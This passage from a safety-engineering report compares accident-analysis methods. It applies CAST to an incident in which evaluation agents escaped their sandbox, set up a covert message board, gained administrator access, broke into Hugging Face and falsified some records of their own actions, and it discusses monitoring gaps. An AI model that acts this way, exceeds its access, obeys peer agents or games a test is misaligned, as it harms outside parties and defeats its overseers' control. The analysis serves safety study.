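| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the service | After an alert, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
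| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents brought the service down | Security staff found the compromise, rebuilt the service and closed known weaknesses; evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluations |
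| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and then the public |

The breach came more than six weeks after the first observation by OpenAI staff, and OpenAI took nine more days to learn that its agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had detected, ended and announced the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The two companies made the connection three days later, when credentials that OpenAI's responders had found matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

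### Why the evaluations continued

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. A CAST analyst would ask what those signs looked like to the people who received them. The table below gives a rough version of the control structure, with process models that are partly inferences from the two reports:

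| Controller | Means of control | What it took to be true | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Tasks, instructions, limits on reasoning, starting and stopping runs | Each agent works alone on its task | Routine monitoring of the agents' written reasoning |
| Infrastructure staff | Sandboxes, network rules, the shared service | Blocking direct internet access keeps agents offline | Reliable signs that the service had become a way out |
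| Security staff | Investigations, repairs, stopping a run | The problem is a compromised service | The full significance of what colleagues had seen in May and June |
| Managers | Rules for escalating and pausing | Existing procedures will bring serious problems to them | A single account of all the warnings |
| Agents | Code, messages, credentials | A correct flag is not enough to pass | How OpenAI really scored the test |
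| Hugging Face | Accounts, permissions, server security | Valid credentials belong to their users | Who was behind the activity |
| Governments | Duties to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Published frameworks describe the important safeguards | Data on how the safeguards work in practice |

The first warning matches the lost signal in the Carlucci study. A team saw the messages in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know the message board existed or understand its importance. OpenAI has not explained where the information stopped being passed on.

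The alert on 27 June is a different kind of problem, because the feedback did arrive. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared service to communicate, but the on-call staff still advised against stopping the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A possible one is that ExploitGym is designed to make models attack software, so signs of an attack inside the research environment could have looked like the test working normally, an explanation that a security team elsewhere would not have had.

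On 5 July, responders found clear evidence that agents had taken over the service. They took it offline, removed a shared credential and closed the weaknesses they knew about. These were sensible repairs to a service, but OpenAI later wrote that nobody had yet understood the broader implications of the messages and internet access. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it again less than 47 hours later.

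No government body appears in OpenAI's account of the detection or the response. Carlucci and colleagues note that California and the European Union require AI companies to publish safety frameworks, but regulation does not generally require operational figures, such as how long staff take to act on an alert. A regulator that had read only OpenAI's framework would have been unlikely to notice what happened in May or June.

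OpenAI's planned changes address several of these flaws. Another AI model will monitor agents' written reasoning and actions wherever they have tools, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause or end a run, one of the details the Carlucci study found missing from public documents.

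Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on how early the monitor reacts. On 11 July, agents uploaded a file designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose information, and 29 minutes later live credentials were on the message board. OpenAI says the agents' earlier behaviour would have triggered the new monitoring and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company tested this after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if people act on it, as the June alert showed.

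### A channel that nobody drew

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them joined the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 took part in the attack. By pooling their work, the agents reached some milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even over a long run.

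An analyst drawing the system as OpenAI intended it would have drawn a line from each agent to the package service but none between agents. The Carlucci structure has only one agent, so it can't include such a line either. After the breach, a CAST analyst can add the line. An analyst working beforehand could usefully ask whether one agent can leave anything in a shared tool that another can read. The package service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, so an analyst who asked this would have flagged it.

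Asking that question would not have revealed every route. Agents also exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, although METR thinks these carried only a small share of the communication. Developers can therefore use a list of known channels to design sandboxes, but not to prove that agents are isolated. For this reason, OpenAI's plan relies on several independent barriers, so that an agent that gets past one still meets another.

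The agents also built a control structure of their own. More than 50 had found the main message board within a few hours of its first message. One agent soon became a coordinator and assigned hundreds of tasks. During its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In nine of 30 runs that METR sampled at random, the agent had received work traceable to this coordinator. Agents adopted words such as "hold", "veto" and "stop" to manage shared systems. Some acted as recruiters, persuading others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing.

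In Leveson's theory, control structures change over time, but the changes in her Bhopal example took years and Uber's removal of the second operator took months. In this incident, isolated agents formed a hierarchy within about a day. It weakened just as suddenly on 12 July, when many runs, including those of the main coordinators METR had identified, ended for reasons METR could not determine. A single diagram of the control structure would be wrong for most of the period. An analyst could draw one for each stage, such as before the first message, during the early requests for help, after coordinators began assigning work, and during the attack.

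When an incident involves many agents, the analyst can't examine every controller as closely as CAST requires. Investigators of the Tempe crash had one operator to understand, while METR had about 1,200 agents. Grouping them into coordinators, recruiters and ordinary participants makes the analysis manageable, but the analyst must then assume that agents in the same group acted for similar reasons.

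It is also hard to say who was in control at a given moment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after identifying this as unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no authority over the first, but agents did not consistently distrust goals from their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. A CAST analyst would recommend training agents to recognise whose instructions to follow and also enforcing the limits outside the agents.

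### What written reasoning can establish

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This record seems to provide a process model in plain words, which driving networks lack. Ezell and colleagues consider such records especially useful for investigating agents. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups: system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available; and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or carries out its decisions. They use these terms to classify behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

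The July breach fits these groups fairly well. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, which is a system factor. Impossible tasks and messages from other agents were part of the context. The agents misunderstood the scoring and decided to continue the attack after recognising that it was out of scope. But the framework has no category for the on-call staff who let a run continue, so an analyst would need CAST to cover them.

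Ezell and colleagues also list the records that investigators need. METR's access to OpenAI was generous by the standards of the industry, but it still had gaps:

| Recommended record | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Inputs, reasoning and actions | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, most of them missing a small part |
| Time of each action | Approximate start and end times for each run; METR had to estimate the rest |
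| Tool records | A copy of the main message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Information about training | Little, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Access to the same models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |

The clearest finding from the agents' written reasoning is that they had a false belief about their test. Within hours, they could work out the flags without solving the tasks. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, puts it at four hours. But some had read the public ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. In many cases, agents that already had the right flag kept attacking Hugging Face to get it accepted, which did not raise their scores.

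Their behaviour supports this explanation. Agents trying only to get the flag could have submitted it and stopped, but these went on for days looking for ways to make it appear legitimate. The written reasoning explains actions that would otherwise make little sense, so an analyst doesn't have to take it on trust.

Other conclusions are less certain. Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. OpenAI and METR also disagree about the motive for the attack. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions to the test, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. This affects the choice of remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would reduce the incentive to attack in OpenAI's account but would do less in METR's.

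The records of what agents did were not fully reliable either. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which agents falsified some record of their own actions. The falsifications appeared to be small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the transcripts METR received differ from those logs.

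The agents showed little sign of falsifying their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read it. Their written plans may therefore be better evidence in this case than some records of their actions. Aviation investigators, by contrast, can usually trust a flight recorder more than a pilot's memory. But agents' reasoning could become less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide its plans to cheat.

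METR also had more text than people could read in six days on OpenAI's premises, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One summary described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR's researchers caught that error but expect they missed others.

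The best test of the agents' supposed belief would be to run them again, tell them that any correct flag will pass, and see whether they leave Hugging Face alone. METR could not run this test on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and had withdrawn it even from its own researchers. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented investigators from repeating the failure under different conditions.

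### A control flaw or an objective of its own?

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was trying to pass its test. CAST can describe much of what followed without treating the agents as attackers with a plan of their own. In CAST, a controller needs a goal, and these agents had one they often could not reach. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 percent), and METR reports that many of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to join the board.

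Training had encouraged this persistence. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original broke into the place where it was stored, copied it and received a reward. On this view, the agents' objective is an ordinary finding about the training pipeline, since people chose the rewards and did not notice what they were reinforcing. The software and standing instructions around the agents also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that adding those used in its commercial products could reduce agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

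But the agents already knew the most important constraint. Their instructions were to use only the specified weakness, and one wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Better feedback could not have taught them anything new on this point. The agents also responded to repairs by looking for another way through. Chemicals in a plant don't do this, so a recommendation that blocks the path of the last accident is less useful against these agents than in a chemical plant.

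Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in FRAM, a third method in their study. FRAM traces how everyday variations in work can combine to cause harm, and it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately worked around its monitors would violate that assumption. CAST doesn't require this assumption, but its usual questions about missing information and mistaken beliefs are also better suited to controllers that would keep to the constraint if they could.

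The scoring error shows why correcting a process model may not be enough. If the agents had known that OpenAI checked only the flag, many might have submitted it on the first day, and the attack on Hugging Face might never have happened. The test would then have recorded successes that the models had not earned, and OpenAI might have overestimated their abilities. The false belief helps to explain the breach, but an analysis also needs to explain why the agents put the score ahead of the task, because correcting the belief alone would not change that preference.

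An analyst can look inside the control structure for part of the origin of an agent's aims, because those aims come largely from training that its developer controls. Robodebt's ministers, by contrast, came with their own aims. OpenAI reviewed past training and found an increase in agents' probing of systems outside their tasks, and in the more serious forms of unauthorised communication, during a training run that contributed to the research model. A CAST analyst would ask who could have seen this at the time and why nobody was measuring it. OpenAI now plans to set thresholds at which it will intervene during training.

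Finding out what a trained model will pursue in a new situation requires a different kind of investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate which "motives" drove an agent in a serious incident and how training and deployment produced them, ideally with independent researchers doing or checking the work. METR could not do this for the July breach because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, so most of the evidence in this reconstruction about the people involved comes from OpenAI, their employer.

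## How does CAST compare with AcciMap, FRAM and HFACS on the same accident?

An analyst who applies only CAST to an accident can't easily tell which of her findings come from the accident and which come from the method. Applying several methods to the same accident helps separate the two. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists AcciMap, FRAM, HFACS and CAST as widely used in safety research. Stanton applied all four to the Tempe crash in a study of eight methods that included the published CAST analysis described earlier.

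### How the other three methods work

AcciMap is the closest relative of CAST, because both draw on Jens Rasmussen's hierarchy of risk management. Rasmussen introduced it in 1997, using the example of an oil truck that crashed and spilled its load into a reservoir. The analyst divides a page into six levels:

1. Government policy and budgets
2. Regulators and associations
3. Company management, and sometimes local government
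4. Technical and operational management
5. Physical processes and the actions of the people involved
6. Equipment and surroundings

An AcciMap analyst writes each decision, action, failure or condition that contributed to the accident in a box at its level, draws an arrow from each box to whatever it influenced, and then looks for remedies level by level. AcciMap has no standard list of failures. According to Stanton, this lets it fit any industry, but it also makes the results depend on the analyst's judgement and hard to combine across many accidents. He also notes that an AcciMap highlights decisions rather than the factors that influenced them. A CAST analyst has to investigate those factors in the third step.

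FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, comes from a 2012 book by Erik Hollnagel. It starts from the work a system has to do rather than from what went wrong. The analyst lists the system's functions and describes each by six aspects. For the function "classify obstacles" in Uber's software, she might write:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A detected object |
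| Output | What it produces | A class, such as "bicycle" |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can begin | The software is running in autonomous mode |
| Resource | What it needs while it runs | Sensors and computing power |
| Control | What supervises or regulates it | The designers' rules for each class |
| Time | Limits on when it must happen | Before the car is too close to stop |

In FRAM, two functions are coupled when the output of one is the input, resource or control of the other. The analyst considers how each function normally varies and which variations could combine to cause harm. For example, a late classification by the software and a glance away by the driver may each be harmless alone, but together they can kill someone. The analyst then recommends ways to monitor or reduce the variation. FRAM can therefore explain an accident in which everyone was working much as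 usual.

HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme, is a set of categories that Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation. They built it on the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which pictures an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. HFACS gives names to the holes, in four tiers:

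- **Organisational influences:** how the organisation manages its resources, its climate and its processes.
- **Unsafe supervision:** inadequate supervision, badly planned operations, known problems left uncorrected, and violations by supervisors.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts:** the physical and technological environment, the mental and physical condition of the operators, and their teamwork and readiness for work.
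- **Unsafe acts:** errors of skill, decision or perception, and routine or exceptional violations of rules.

An analyst using HFACS reads the accident report and assigns each failure to one of 19 categories, which are grouped into tiers. Because the categories are the same for every accident, she can count how often each one occurs across hundreds of accidents. The drawback is that she may focus on failures that are already on the list. The original version also has no categories above the level of the organisation, although later users have added some for government.

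### What each method found at Tempe

Stanton's four analyses recorded different kinds of things, so their totals are not scores. The figures for AcciMap and CAST are counts of the entries in his charts:

| Method | What it recorded | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Events, decisions and conditions | About 40, on eight levels |
| FRAM | Functions | 13, of which 7 were abnormal |
| HFACS | Failures | 12: one organisational, two supervisory, six preconditions, three unsafe acts |
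| CAST | Flaws in control or feedback | 14, from international standards down to the car |

For the AcciMap, Stanton added levels for international influences and national committees. Its long list also includes neutral events, such as switching the car to self-driving mode. Its distinctive feature is its history of why Uber was testing in Arizona. Boxes for competition between companies, investment opportunities and expected economic growth sit above the dispute over permits in California and the governor's invitation to Arizona. None of these appears in Stanton's CAST chart, perhaps because a market has no obvious place in a control structure, since it is not a controller. CAST's search for systemic factors does cover such pressures, but his analysis did not reach that step.

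The CAST chart includes some missing controls that the AcciMap does not. Volvo did not stop Uber from disabling its safety system, nobody required a risk assessment before testing, and the police had not stopped a pedestrian who was under the influence of drugs. An analyst drawing an AcciMap could add all three, but she is less likely to think of them because she works from what happened, while a CAST analyst asks what each controller should have enforced. However, an analyst who is prompted to look for missing controls at every level will usually find some, even if they do not help explain the accident. The policing of intoxicated pedestrians, for example, probably does not belong in an explanation of this crash.

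All seven abnormal functions in the FRAM analysis were close to the collision. The pedestrian did not read the sign, find a safe place to cross or check for traffic, and there were problems with classifying obstacles, warning the driver, monitoring the road and controlling the car. The analysis includes no managers or regulators. It also makes little use of FRAM's main idea, which is to trace how ordinary variations combine, and instead sorts functions into normal and abnormal.

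HFACS reserves its "unsafe acts" category for people, which is a problem for analysing AI incidents in general. The three unsafe acts in Stanton's table are the pedestrian's choice of where to cross, the driver's loss of awareness and her use of the phone. The software misclassified Herzberg and did not brake, but Stanton had to list the misclassification under the technological environment, as a background condition. CAST treats the software as a controller with its own unsafe control actions, and FRAM treats "classify obstacles" as a function like any other. An organisation that used HFACS to count failures of automated cars would record many human errors and equipment problems, but few decisions by software.

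### Why the experts preferred AcciMap

Three human factors experts rated the eight methods. Their ratings of these four included:

| Criterion | AcciMap | FRAM | HFACS | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all levels of the system | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Complexity | Low | High | Low | High |
| Reliance on subject experts | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Built-in classification of factors | No | No | Yes | Yes |
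| Suitability for road accidents | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Ease of use | High | Low | High | Low |
| Time to apply | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Training needed | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Ease of interpreting the result | High | Low | High | Medium |

The experts also checked each method against seven tenets of accident causation. According to these, accidents have many contributing factors, involve many actors, arise from interactions, depend on how well the levels of a system work together, involve poor communication and feedback, follow a gradual drift from safe to unsafe performance, and need a combination of triggering events. AcciMap met six, more than any other method. It did not show the gradual drift. Stanton thinks a method would need some way to animate change over time to do so.

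Stanton recommended AcciMap for investigating road collisions in Britain, where about 1,700 people die on the roads each year. The British government had given the RAC Foundation £480,000 to test new ways of investigating collisions, and several English police forces were recruiting staff to collect and analyse the data. A method that takes little training and time is very useful in these conditions, even if each analysis is shallower. He also asked for a classification scheme, which HFACS already has, along with guidance on linking events, training materials and a pilot study before investigators adopted AcciMap.

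### How far to trust the ratings

The panel consisted of Stanton, Paul Salmon of the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, and Guy Walker of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. In the journal version of the study, Stanton, Salmon, Walker and their co-authors explain that they judged the practical criteria from their own expertise and their experience of doing the analyses. They did not time newcomers or ask investigators to try the methods. None of the three panel members created CAST, and they may have found it "hard to use" partly because they were less familiar with it.

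The ratings should be read with caution because Salmon had already recommended a form of AcciMap seven years earlier. Simple favouritism doesn't explain them, though. Stanton co-created one of the eight methods, EAST Broken Links, which maps the tasks, people and information in a system as networks. All three authors had written a book about EAST, yet they rated it below AcciMap.

The criteria also favoured AcciMap, because both the seven tenets and the system levels come from the 1997 work in which Rasmussen introduced it. Stanton acknowledges this about the tenets, writing that AcciMap's good performance is "perhaps" no surprise. A panel that took its criteria from Leveson's theory might have asked whether a method identifies each controller's process model, and AcciMap would have done badly on that question. The objection applies less to CAST's coverage of all the levels, though that result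 also partly reflects CAST's own roots in Rasmussen's work.

The Tempe crash influenced the ratings less than the study's design suggests. The experts judged each method's coverage of the levels by what it typically analyses and explicitly guides an analyst to include, which they could have done without any crash. This makes the ratings less sensitive to the errors in the preliminary facts, but it also means that this single case adds little support to them.

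Using preliminary facts weakened the test of CAST more. Stanton describes CAST as having two stages, a control structure and then a detailed analysis of key people in it, but for Tempe he presented only the control structure. The second stage needs evidence about what engineers, managers and operators knew, and most of that came out later. His study therefore compares a finished AcciMap with only the first stage of CAST. A full CAST would have found more but taken even longer, so the rating for time would probably stand.

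A fairer test would use separate teams and a known answer. A 2022 study on MIT's list of STAMP publications compared STPA with HAZOP, a standard method for finding hazards in chemical plants. Independent teams analysed a real system without knowing that its flaws had already caused accidents. The STPA team found hazardous human and automated behaviour that the HAZOP team missed, and made recommendations that would have prevented the accidents. Leveson's collaborator John Thomas co-wrote the study, so it was not independent of the method's developers. It tested how well the methods predict hazards rather than how well they explain an accident, but researchers could compare CAST and AcciMap in a similar way. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, found no meaningful difference in consistency between AcciMap and CAST when the same analysts repeated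 their work.

### One fact under four methods

The Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off when the car hit Herzberg. Stanton recorded this in all four analyses, but he drew up a full list of recommendations only from the AcciMap. The other remedies below are therefore partly a reconstruction of where each method leads:

| Method | How it records the disabled braking | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
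| AcciMap | A decision by Uber's engineers, which left the car unable to brake in an emergency | Leave the car's own safety systems on |
| FRAM | "Control vehicle" varied because a resource it needed was missing | Restore the braking, or don't start a test without a working substitute |
| HFACS | A fault in the technological environment, and an organisation that did not identify risky behaviour by its engineers | Change the equipment; assess human and technical risks before testing |
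| CAST | A missing control action in the car, a hazard that Uber had not identified, and no restriction by Volvo | Settle which controller may brake and when, and replace any protection that a company removes |

The AcciMap remedy, telling the engineers to leave the Volvo's system on, is the clearest but would have been the hardest to follow. Leaving the system on would have brought back the radar and braking conflicts that the NTSB later described, which Uber and Volvo had to resolve first.

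Stanton could not have known this in 2018. An analyst with the final report could add a box for the conflict to the AcciMap and reach the same remedy as a CAST analyst, but an AcciMap is complete without that box. CAST requires the analyst to ask why disabling the brakes made sense to the engineers, and in this accident the reason determines which remedy will work.

The facts available to an analyst can matter more than the method. Appicharla (2025), in *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, reanalysed the crash from the final report, combining the Swiss cheese model with a fault-tree checklist called MORT. His account includes the one-second delay that Uber's software imposed before braking. All eight of Stanton's analyses omit this delay because it wasn't in the preliminary information. Appicharla also attributes much of the design to mental biases among the engineers, but this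 is closer to a guess than a finding because he worked only from documents.

He also complains that the NTSB did not establish why the software's classification of Herzberg kept changing, or ask Uber whether its training data had gaps. None of these methods would have fixed that. An analyst can correctly record the misclassification as a box in an AcciMap, a variable function in FRAM, an equipment problem in HFACS, or a flaw in the process model in CAST, but none of these entries explains what the network had learned.

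### Other accidents

Comparisons from other fields agree that the methods differ but disagree about how much this matters. *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP on an accident in led outdoor activities, found significant differences between them, and recommended a modified AcciMap with failure categories specific to each industry. *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems* (Blane, Rafferty and Stanton, 2012) examined the shooting down of two American helicopters over Iraq, one of Leveson's early cases for STAMP. Salmon took part in both the outdoor-activities study and the Tempe study, so their recommendations of AcciMap are not independent.

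Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, provide a check from another university. They studied the derailment at Grayrigg in north-west England, where a passenger train ran over faulty points in February 2007. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. The bars that held the moving rails in position had failed one after another. A manager had agreed to combine a routine track inspection with his own, partly because of short staffing and restricted track access, but he forgot to check the points. The maintenance records wrongly showed that he had.

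Underwood and Waterson analysed the derailment with AcciMap, STAMP and a version of the Swiss cheese model used by Australia's transport investigators. They found that all three methods took a systems approach, but that AcciMap and the Swiss cheese version presented findings more concisely, while STAMP expressed systems theory more clearly. Critics of the Swiss cheese model, including Leveson, say it reduces an accident to a sequence. Reason and his colleagues say they meant that factors from different levels combine, not that they form a chain, and Underwood and Waterson largely sided with them.

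The false maintenance record is an example of where that extra clarity can be useful. An AcciMap shows the record as a box leading towards the derailment, while a control structure shows it as feedback from the track to the managers, reporting an inspection that never took place. The analyst is then likely to ask what else the managers learned only from records filled in by hand. This application is this report's own, and a careful investigator could ask the same question using any of the methods.

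The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, involved automation and are a case closer to AI. The NTSB puts the deaths at 189 and 157. Both aircraft had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. MCAS could act repeatedly and did not appear in the pilots' manuals. *Integrating Swiss Cheese and STAMP Model* (David, Momoh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the crashes with both the Swiss cheese model and STAMP. Its Swiss cheese table lists 14 failures for the first crash and 12 for the second, across design, certification, maintenance, training and the response in flight. Its STAMP analysis, which does not follow the steps of CAST, connects the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and the pilots.

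Both analyses include many of the same facts, such as the single sensor, the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing and the lack of training. The table makes it easy to see that the two crashes shared the dangerous design but involved different maintenance problems. The STAMP analysis adds that delegation gave Boeing a conflict of interest and Boeing relied on assumptions about how pilots would react.

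In *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (2024), Lopes Rose extends a published CAST of the same crashes by asking why Boeing's safety assessment had not revealed the danger. He found four weaknesses in the industry's guidance for such assessments. The guidance did too little to integrate human factors with safety, help engineers identify their assumptions, cover accidents in which nothing fails, and deal with causes that affect one another in loops.

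The remedy for the pilots' ignorance of MCAS depends on how far the analysis traces its causes. If the analysis records only "pilots unaware of the system", the remedy is training. If it finds that Boeing had assumed how pilots would react, the remedy is to test that assumption. If it finds that the guidance gave engineers little help in spotting assumptions, the remedy is a new standard, which would also apply to aircraft without MCAS. The method doesn't account for all of this depth, because Lopes Rose was writing an MIT thesis about safety standards, with Leveson as his adviser, and people who set out to examine standards tend to find faults in them.

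MIT's list also includes a CAST analysis of the loss of Air France flight 447, by Leveson, Darren Straker and Shem Malmquist, and a 2021 project at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Commission staff who learned CAST identified causes of nuclear events that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas was one of the project's authors, so, as at Tempe, people with a stake in the method took part in assessing it.

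### Which method for which purpose

AcciMap suits an investigator who has limited time, many collisions to cover, or an audience of ministers and managers who need to see on one page how decisions made far from the road contributed. It is also the easiest method for recording commercial and political pressure. In the Robodebt case, an analyst could put the demand for budget savings at the top of the chart without having to describe it as a flawed attempt to control a hazard.

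HFACS is for counting contributing factors across many accidents. A regulator with 500 reports of crashes involving driver-assistance systems could use it to find out how often they involved fatigue, poor supervision or rule-breaking. The regulator would first need to add categories for decisions by software, or the results would overstate people's role.

FRAM is most useful when nothing clearly failed and the people doing the work can describe how they normally adapt to delays and shortages. Interviews with Uber's other operators about an ordinary night shift would suit a FRAM analysis better than data from the last six seconds before the crash. The analyst will need to study managers and regulators separately.

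CAST is the better choice when software and people share control and the remedy depends on the assumptions each acted on. Most of the AI incidents in the earlier sections fit this description, and CAST is worth the extra time when such an incident is serious. However, Stanton points out that CAST assumes a hierarchy, while relationships between organisations are not always hierarchical. The agents in the Hugging Face breach took instructions from peers who had no authority over them, so it would help to map who influenced whom before deciding who was supposed to control whom.

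An investigator could also combine the methods by drawing an AcciMap in a few days, finding the two or three decisions where most of the arrows converge, and using CAST to investigate only those. At Tempe, the decisions to remove the second operator and disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking would have been good candidates.

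## Do different analysts reach the same CAST findings?

An investigator who applies CAST only to the two or three decisions that seem to matter most might choose different ones from a colleague with the same evidence. If their findings then differ, it is hard to tell how much of either report comes from the accident and how much from the analyst. Researchers who study this distinguish reliability (how far analysts agree with one another, or with themselves when they repeat the work later) from validity (how far their findings are right).

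A method can be reliable without being valid. Stanton's analyses of the Tempe crash left out the one-second braking delay, and a second team working from the same preliminary facts would have left it out too, so the two teams could have agreed completely on an incomplete account. Analysts can also reach different findings without either being wrong. One may write about the videos that Uber's managers rarely watched and another about the reports that Arizona never asked for.

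### Why validity is hard to test

Researchers can't check an accident analysis against a full list of causes, because no such list exists. They also can't confirm that an analysis is right by waiting to see whether its recommendations work. Kroll and colleagues point out that researchers studying risk reduction can observe error in only one direction. A repeat accident shows that somebody missed something, but the hazard may remain even if the accident doesn't happen again.

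Researchers can test some individual claims. Volvo's simulations, for example, support the claim that switching off its emergency braking mattered. But nobody can test whether Elaine Herzberg would have lived if Uber had had a safety division in 2017, and people use CAST largely for findings of that kind.

In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared practitioners' analyses with an expert analysis, which they used as a substitute for the truth. The practitioners used AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that attaches contributing factors to a network of tasks. All three methods achieved only moderate results, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. An expert analysis is also a doubtful standard. The NTSB's final report contradicted parts of Stanton's own expert account of the Tempe crash, so a practitioner marked against that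 account could have lost points for correct findings.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose two analysts, A and B, study the same crash of a test car. A lists 20 contributing factors, B lists 15, and nine appear on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 9 = 26 different factors. The same result can produce three figures:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all the factors did both analysts find? | 9 ÷ 26 | 35% |
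| What share of A's factors did B also find? | 9 ÷ 20 | 45% |
| What share of B's factors did A also find? | 9 ÷ 15 | 60% |

All three are legitimate, so a figure from one study means little beside a figure from another unless both used the same calculation.

Coarser categories raise the measured overlap. Suppose A wrote that managers rarely watched the operator videos, and B wrote that nothing in the car tracked the operator's eyes. These count as two different factors, but they match if both are filed under "poor monitoring of the operator". If A's 20 factors fall into eight such categories and B's 15 into seven, with six in common, the overlap rises from 35 percent to six out of nine, or 67 percent, although neither analyst has learned anything new about the crash. A single category called "inadequate control" would produce perfect agreement but be useless. Even "poor monitoring of the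 operator" hides a difference the company needs to know about, because reviewing footage and fitting a camera are separate remedies.

### The Sewol ferry studies

The South Korean ferry Sewol sank in April 2014, killing more than 300 passengers. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared two AcciMap analyses of the accident with two STAMP analyses. The STAMP analyses shared 65 percent of their causal factors, and the AcciMap analyses shared 38 percent.

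This is useful evidence because the analysts carried out the whole analysis, including deciding what counted as a factor. But with only one pair for each method, the gap could come from the people or their sources. The measurement is also uncertain, because people can disagree about whether two differently worded factors are the same. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (2017), gave figures of 61 and 31 percent for what appear to be the same four analyses.

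The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 percent, which is evidence that the choice of method can change the list of causes more than the choice of analyst does. Filho and colleagues call this overlap a measure of validity, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The recommendations also varied. In the 2017 paper, Filho and colleagues found that the recommendations reflected each analyst's focus and knowledge, which is a problem for a method whose main product is recommendations.

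### A test on the Uber crash

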